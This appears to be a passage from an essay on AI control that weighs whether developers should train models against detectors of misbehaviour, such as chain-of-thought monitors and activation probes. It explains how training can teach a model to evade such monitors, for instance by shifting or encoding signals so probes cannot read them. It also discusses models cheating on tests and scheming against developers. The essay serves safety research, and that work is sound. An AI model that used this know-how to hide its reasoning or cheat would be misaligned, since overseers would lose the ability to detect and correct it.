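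A developer with two detectors can also train against one and use the other to reject models. For this to work, the second detector has to catch models that have learned to evade the first. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that the correlation between the two detectors' failures matters, not just whether a detector was used in training. It quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who expects that after training against a frozen probe, a developer could probably fit a new probe that works. He is more worried about refitting the probe every 100 steps during training, which might teach the model to represent things in a way that no such probe can read.

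The table compares these strategies using the numbers from the original example. In the last two rows, the penalty aligns 20% of the misaligned models that fail the first detector, and the rest learn to pass it.

| Strategy | Chance that the accepted model is aligned | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty that produces only evasion | 10% | 1 |
| Reject with one detector | 50% | 5.6 |
| Reject with two independent detectors | 90% | 11.1 |
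| Penalize with one, reject with another that still passes 10% of misaligned models | 76% | 3.2 |
| Penalize with one, reject with another that now passes 60% of misaligned models | 35% | 1.5 |

If the second detector's errors remain independent, the mixed strategy is more reliable than rejecting with one detector and uses fewer resources. It is no longer more reliable once the second detector passes more than about 32% of misaligned models. A developer could estimate the share it passes by running the overlap check described earlier on deliberately misaligned models instead of individual texts.

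## Should some detectors never be used in training?

A developer who trains against one detector and rejects models with another has to decide which detectors to use for each. Some researchers would keep all detectors of reasoning or internals out of training, because they expect training to ruin them and leave the developer unable to tell what the model is thinking. Others would use some of these detectors in training as long as enough reliable ones are kept out.

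### The range of positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes a model's thoughts more aligned and partly makes the unaligned ones harder to detect (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*). *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) turned the objection into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on what an interpretability technique reveals about that method. This is because developers need the technique to find out when the model is misbehaving.

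John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to training on judgments of outputs as well. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes his view that rewarding outputs people like solves some problems but also rewards bad behavior that looks good, which makes the remaining problems harder to find. He would prefer to understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write a goal directly into the model. The essay doubts that anyone can learn to do this, and adds that if the model kept learning afterward, the changes to its weights might distort the goal.

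Nanda (2026) defends research on the forbidden technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, but does not claim that developers should use it on their most advanced models. He argues that all training pushes a model toward some imperfect measure of good behavior, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Internals might also reveal things that are hard to specify otherwise, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He was responding partly to criticism of Goodfire, a company that wants to use interpretability tools to predict what each piece of training data would teach a model, and then change what the model learns.

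Bronson Schoen commented on Nanda's post that having a held-out detector matters most. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* partly agrees, and suggests collecting many different detectors, training with some and saving the others for evaluation.

Byrnes accepts the ban for straightforward training of language models but defends one form of training on internals, modeled on the human brain. People feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system evidently responds to beliefs, as a reward based on an interpretability tool would. In Byrnes's account, this reward changes only desires, while beliefs change when predictions turn out to be wrong, so the reward doesn't push beliefs to become unreadable. An AI system built this way would need separate parts for beliefs and desires, which language models don't have.

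Byrnes corrected this account on February 13, 2026. If the system happens to try a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the detector, the reward will make that plan more common. The system might also reach such a plan in small steps. His design therefore removes the direct pressure on beliefs, but selection can still favor plans that evade the detector. A reader suggested approximating the design in a language model by applying the detector's signal only to the weights responsible for desires, though nobody knows whether such weights exist.

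### The case for a total ban

The case for banning all training against detectors of reasoning and internals has four premises:

1. Every detector misses some unwanted reasoning.
2. Training against a detector teaches the model to produce what the detector misses.
3. The developer doesn't notice, because the alarms stop whether the model has improved or learned to evade the detector.
4. The developer has no other detector that could show the difference.

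If all four are true, such training leaves the developer with a model that may be no safer and no means of finding out.

The claim that every detector misses something is hard to dispute. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that a model's weights will have room for arbitrary deception unless AI changes fundamentally. The best objection is that a detector needs to catch only the kinds of concealment that training can produce. Byrnes makes an exception for interpretability tools thorough enough to catch every bad thought, but he considers them unlikely to be achieved. Even if such a tool existed, its developer would have trouble confirming that it caught every kind of concealment training could produce, since nobody can list the possible encodings. The claim therefore holds, but it is just as true of the human ratings and automated judges that developers already use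 in training.

Nanda disputes the claim that training finds these gaps, because training usually takes the easiest path. If good behavior also earns a high reward, the training can work as long as fooling the detector is harder than behaving well. Nanda says this seems to have worked to some extent in a study he took part in, and the lie-detector experiments described earlier also produced honest models under some conditions. He expects the purpose of the training to matter too, so using internals to stop a model from adding needless error handling to its code should do little damage to a developer's ability to audit it.

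The reply is that good behavior is often harder than bad behavior in the cases developers care about most. For example, a model that can't solve a programming problem honestly has no easy alternative to cheating. The premise that good behavior is easier holds only for some training, so the case for a ban depends on whether developers can tell when it holds.

Nanda expects it to be easy to show that a technique has taught a model to hide something, and says that outside researchers could do it if the company selling the technique never checked. But any check for hidden misbehavior is itself a detector, whether it is a hidden test, a new probe or an experiment that swaps chains of thought. The loss goes unnoticed if, and only if, training has spoiled all of these substitutes too, so the argument rests mainly on the fourth premise.

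Nanda disputes that premise, pointing out that interpretability includes many techniques. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes may still work, as may activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for a different concept may also still work. Several readers of the 2026 essay were less confident. One wrote that a developer must not train on anything even remotely similar to the held-out test. Another said that for many detectors, nobody knows whether they would be valid held-out tests, because their errors may be correlated with those of the detectors used in training.

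The essay's author replied that a developer can also judge a training method by thinking through what it is likely to reward. The author added that parents rarely avoid teaching a child how to behave in some situations just to test how well other lessons have generalized, but admitted that the analogy is imperfect. It is also not very reassuring, because parents can watch a child for years and correct mistakes, while a developer may have to decide whether to release a model after a few weeks of testing.

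The four premises justify a narrower rule than a total ban. A developer should not train against a detector without good evidence that another detector would reveal what the first one misses after training. How much this rules out depends on what other detectors exist. Nanda says that there are no lie detectors he trusts, and he describes the role of interpretability in Anthropic's published safety reports as experimental. He concludes that we shouldn't worry too much about damaging these tools. But if they aren't yet good enough to audit a model, they can't replace a chain-of-thought monitor, which is a reason to keep chain-of-thought monitors out of training for now.

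### Outputs, reasoning and internals

Schoen's comment also explains why training on outputs might be safer than training on internals. A model's activations produce its reasoning, which shapes its output. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on reasoning can still check the internals. A developer who trains on internals has no earlier stage to check, so if a detector of internals stops raising alarms after training against it, the model may now be hiding things there too.

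This is a reason for the usual convention, but the levels are not fully separate. As described earlier, training on outputs alone can make the reasoning before them less informative. The detector kept as a check also doesn't have to be upstream of the one used in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* arranges detectors by how much behavior they cover, from a probe that reads part of a single pass through the network to a review of what an agent did over several months. A developer who trained with the probe could still use the review as a check.

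That check works only for misbehavior that has already occurred. It can't reveal a plan that the model will carry out only in a rare, high-stakes situation, but a detector of reasoning or internals might. So although the two kinds of detector can check each other, detectors of reasoning or internals are harder to replace.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and AI safety researcher whom the essay quotes, would allow training on either reasoning or results but not on both. He thinks training a model to imitate a teacher's reasoning is fairly safe, but doubts it would produce the most capable models. Rewarding only results leads to cheating, but the cheating is visible in the chain of thought. Combining the two would reward a model for cheating without mentioning it. The essay's author speculates that the order of training matters too. If a developer finishes one kind of training before starting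 the other, the model may overwrite what it learned first instead of learning to satisfy both at once.

### A frozen probe and a probe that keeps changing

Whether a developer can replace a damaged detector also depends on how they used the original. A linear probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a fixed number, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a model has only two activations, A and B. At first, B is always 0, and A is 1 when the model lies and 0 when it is honest, so a probe that reads A catches every lie.

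If the developer trains against this probe and keeps it frozen, the model might move the signal from A to B, and the old probe would then catch nothing. But if the developer fits a new probe to labeled examples from the finished model, that probe will find the signal in B and again catch every lie.

Now suppose the developer refits the probe every 100 steps during training. Whenever the signal moves, the next probe detects it and the penalty returns. The model can escape the penalty permanently only if it stops lying or represents lies in a way that no linear probe can read. For example, A and B might be equal when the model is honest (both 0 or both 1) and different when it lies. Whatever weights the probe uses, the two honest cases have the same average score as the two dishonest ones, so no threshold can separate them. A nonlinear probe that checks whether A and B differ would still detect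 every lie, but linear probes would no longer work on this model.

Nanda expects repeated refitting of the probe to make the training more effective, but he fears it could make the model unreadable to probes in general. A reader objected that if the model responded to the first probe by moving the signal to another place where a linear probe could find it, it would probably do the same the next time. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on the model to become unreadable to all probes.

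Both could be right. In a run of 5,000 steps, the developer refits the probe about 50 times. Suppose that after each refit the model has only a 3% chance of switching to an unreadable form, and that it never switches back because it no longer has a penalty to avoid. It then has a 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%, chance of switching at some point. If it also has a 6% chance of giving up lying after each refit, it will end up honest in about two thirds of runs and unreadable in about one third. Refitting therefore makes sense only if honesty is considerably easier to learn than an unreadable form, or if the developer has a different kind of detector in reserve.

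How the probe's score enters training may also matter. A developer can calculate how each activation affects the score and adjust the weights to lower it directly. In reinforcement learning, the score usually affects only how strongly training reinforces each output. Nanda is less worried about this indirect use. Another reader suspected it was worse, because a direct adjustment would mostly defeat one particular probe, while reinforcement learning might teach habits that defeat many.

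Nanda pointed out that a common type of reward model is essentially a linear probe on a network's last layer, and that developers have trained with such models without any obvious harm to interpretability. The comparison is imperfect because a reward model normally reads its own activations, not those of the model in training. In this respect it resembles the probe in the lie-detector experiments, which always read the original model. Nanda lists the difference between direct and indirect use as an open question.

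### When a good detector stays unused

Keeping an accurate detector out of training also has a drawback, because training with it might have prevented some of the misbehavior that it can otherwise only detect afterward. An invented example shows when holding it out is still worthwhile. If 20 of every 100 models that a developer trains are misaligned, a held-out probe catches 95% of them with no false alarms, and the developer withholds every model the probe flags, then the developer releases only 1 misaligned model for every 100 it trains.

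Suppose that training with the probe reduces the number of misaligned models to 5, but that the probe then catches only 10% of them. If the developer acts on every alarm, it releases 4.5 misaligned models on average, so holding the probe out is better. But if the developer ignores the alarms, training with the probe is better, because the developer releases 5 misaligned models instead of 20. Under these assumptions, holding the probe out is better only if the developer acts on more than about 81% of alarms.

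A detector of internals may struggle to meet that standard. Redwood Research argues that a suspicious probe reading probably wouldn't convince enough people to take expensive action, such as withdrawing a model, unless it were supported by behavior that people can understand. One way to find such behavior is to use the probe to search for a situation in which the model does something clearly wrong. This gives stronger evidence without training on the probe's readings, though a long enough search might make any model look bad.

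The calculation also changes if the developer can fit a new probe after training. If the new probe catches 80% of the 5 remaining misaligned models, the developer releases only 1, the same as with a held-out probe, and discards 4 models instead of 19. This is the best case for training with a frozen probe, but it depends entirely on whether the new probe works, which the developer has to verify on models known to be misaligned.

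*If character consistency between CoT and output blocks matters for character robustness* describes how leaving the chain of thought untrained may also conflict with character training, in which a developer teaches a model to have a stable and decent personality. The reasoning of Anthropic's models reads more like the assistant's voice, while that of OpenAI's models often reads like a detached planner deciding what the assistant should write. If a model reasons in the assistant's voice and then acts well, training may reinforce good motives rather than skill at predicting what good behavior looks like.

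If so, a developer who relies on character training would have an incentive to train the reasoning to sound like the assistant. The post's author calls this story speculative and does not recommend such training. OpenAI employees told the author that they didn't expect the two voices to have to match. A developer could train the character only on answers without reasoning and hope that it spreads to the reasoning. If it did, the reasoning would change even under a ban on rewarding particular reasoning.

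### What to do after an alarm

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists many ways a developer can respond to a detector's flags during training besides penalizing the flagged outputs, which is the response much of the debate assumes. The responses differ in how much they reveal to the model about the detector. A yes-or-no verdict conveys at most one bit. The table compares six responses for a training run of 512,000 outputs, the size used earlier.

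| Response | What affects the model | Most it can convey about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize flagged outputs | A verdict on every output | 512,000 bits |
| Discard flagged outputs | Which outputs are missing from training | 512,000 bits |
| Repair some of 20 flawed environments | Which flaws disappear | 20 bits, plus details of the repairs |
| Teach a general principle | Examples that follow the principle | Depends on how specific the principle is |
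| Retrain from an earlier checkpoint | The decision to restart, and any changes to the training | 1 bit per decision, plus the changes |
| Withhold the model | Nothing | 0 bits |

These are upper limits. If the detector flags only 5% of outputs, its verdicts convey about 0.29 bits each, or about 147,000 bits in total, and training uses only part of that. The differences between the rows are still large enough to matter.

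Discarding flagged outputs can select for evasion almost as strongly as penalizing them. In the earlier example with puzzles, discarding the flagged texts would remove all the plain reasoning and leave only guesses and encoded texts. The encoded texts would score about 0.44 points above the average of the remaining texts, compared with 0.49 under the penalty. A variant is to ask the model whether it misbehaved and discard the outputs where it admits it did, but this would reward the model for not admitting it.

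Some developers might instead let the model misbehave during training, then train a second model only on the first model's acceptable outputs. The essay cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which the second model still cheated and became misaligned. The second model may have picked up the unwanted tendencies from outputs that looked harmless.

Repairing an environment removes the reward for cheating, so the model has nothing to gain by hiding that cheat. The repair also reveals very little about the detector. The main weakness, described earlier, is that the developer repairs only the flaws that the detector finds.

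The essay expresses the most hope about teaching the model a principle. When a judge detects misbehavior, the developer asks it to describe what went wrong, in both specific and general terms. From this description the developer derives a principle, such as "tell the user when a test has failed", and trains the model to follow it in many situations. The model never learns which of its own texts the detector missed, so it has less opportunity to learn evasion. But a principle that describes the flagged text too closely could teach the model which words to avoid, like the documents about a monitor in the previous experiments. Nobody has yet run an experiment to compare how much this response and a penalty each teach a model to evade the detector.

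Other methods don't need a detector's verdict. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the unwanted behavior, so that the model learns it as a response to the prompt rather than as a habit. This gives the model no information about a detector, but it may cause more misbehavior during training.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint or withholding the model also gives the encoder little or no information about the detector, unless the developer uses the flagged texts to design the next attempt.

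The right response also depends on the type of misbehavior. The essay's author would try to train out careless work and cheating on tests, but thinks a developer who catches a model scheming (secretly working against its developer's intentions) should probably not deploy it. The essay summarizes suggestions from *Catching AIs red-handed* for developers who insist on keeping such a model in use. For example, they could rerun improved monitors on old records to find earlier attempts and study which safeguards stopped the attempt that was caught, both without training the model on the alarm.

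### The burden of proof

Schoen also expects AI companies to adopt any useful training technique unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide their reasoning, which he calls "a completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof". One of his examples is deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules. He says OpenAI adopted it without showing that the model's reasoning stays informative under it.

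The 2026 essay describes deliberative alignment as probably fine. In its first stage, the model imitates reasoning that another copy wrote while it could see the rules, which gives the model little freedom to invent a hidden form of reasoning. In the original version, the judge in the later reinforcement learning stage did not see the reasoning. However, one reader with access to versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training reported that the reasoning in those versions had fewer of the strange repeated words found in the released model. The observation deserves a proper test, but it can't show which part of the later training was responsible, and odd wording doesn't necessarily make reasoning harder to monitor.

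Nanda thinks that to rule out a technique, critics must show that it causes concealment and also that it either fails at its purpose or breaks a useful detector. He thinks it is easy to show that chain-of-thought monitors are useful, because anyone can read a chain of thought and the monitors clearly help. It is harder for detectors that read model internals, whose only important use so far, in his view, is detecting misuse with probes. He worries that a taboo based on untested assumptions would stop promising research.

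The two are partly discussing different decisions. An experiment on a small model that nobody will deploy puts little at risk and may be the only way to find out whether Schoen's fears are justified, so those who want to forbid it should have to explain why. Training a model that millions of people will use is different. The developer has the weights, checkpoints and training records, which outsiders lack, so it can test the effect on other detectors much more easily than critics can.

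People also disagree about how quickly research could lead to use in production. Nanda expects that adding model internals to a company's training system will be so inconvenient that nobody will do it without a major benefit. A reader of his post estimated that the changes would take "at most a few days". If the reader is right, publishing an effective technique could soon lead companies to use it, and they should have a test of its effects ready by then.

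### Training against one detector and measuring the others

A reader of the 2026 essay proposed an experiment that could provide such a test. Researchers would take several methods of detecting misalignment from AuditingBench, a benchmark for such methods, and train a model against one of them. They would then measure how much less often the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the remaining misbehavior. Repeating this for each method would show which ones fail together and which can serve as checks on one another.

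The second detector's overall catch rate could fall after training just because the remaining misdeeds are harder to detect. Suppose that before training, 60 of 100 misdeeds are blatant and 40 are subtle, and that the detector catches 95% of the blatant ones and 50% of the subtle ones, or 77% overall. If training eliminates only the blatant ones, the overall rate drops to 50%, even though the detector is as good as before at catching each type. Researchers would therefore have to compare misdeeds of similar difficulty before and after training.

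They would also need a control model given the same number of penalties at random, because ordinary training can weaken a detector too. If the training works well, few misdeeds will remain for testing detectors. A model that misbehaves in 2% of 1,000 responses provides only 20 examples. If another detector catches 16 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

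As of October 2026, no published version of the full experiment had turned up, but the closest results cover parts of it. After Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained a programming model against a chain-of-thought monitor, the monitor missed nearly all of the model's cheating, but a hidden test still exposed it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an Anthropic study as a sign that a monitor of outputs can stay effective after training against a monitor of reasoning. Both results suggest that a check on what a model does can still work after the model is trained against a monitor of the reasoning it writes beforehand.

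There is much less evidence about detectors of the same general kind, such as two monitors that read the same chain of thought or two probes of the same layer. When Fu and colleagues trained models to disclose what had influenced them, three monitors not used in the training all improved, but by very different amounts. This doesn't show that the monitors would also fail together if a model learned to evade one of them. Nanda doesn't know whether training against a probe would also defeat activation oracles, or whether a new probe would reliably work after training against a frozen one. Developers who train against some of these detectors and keep others for evaluation currently have to guess how independent they are.
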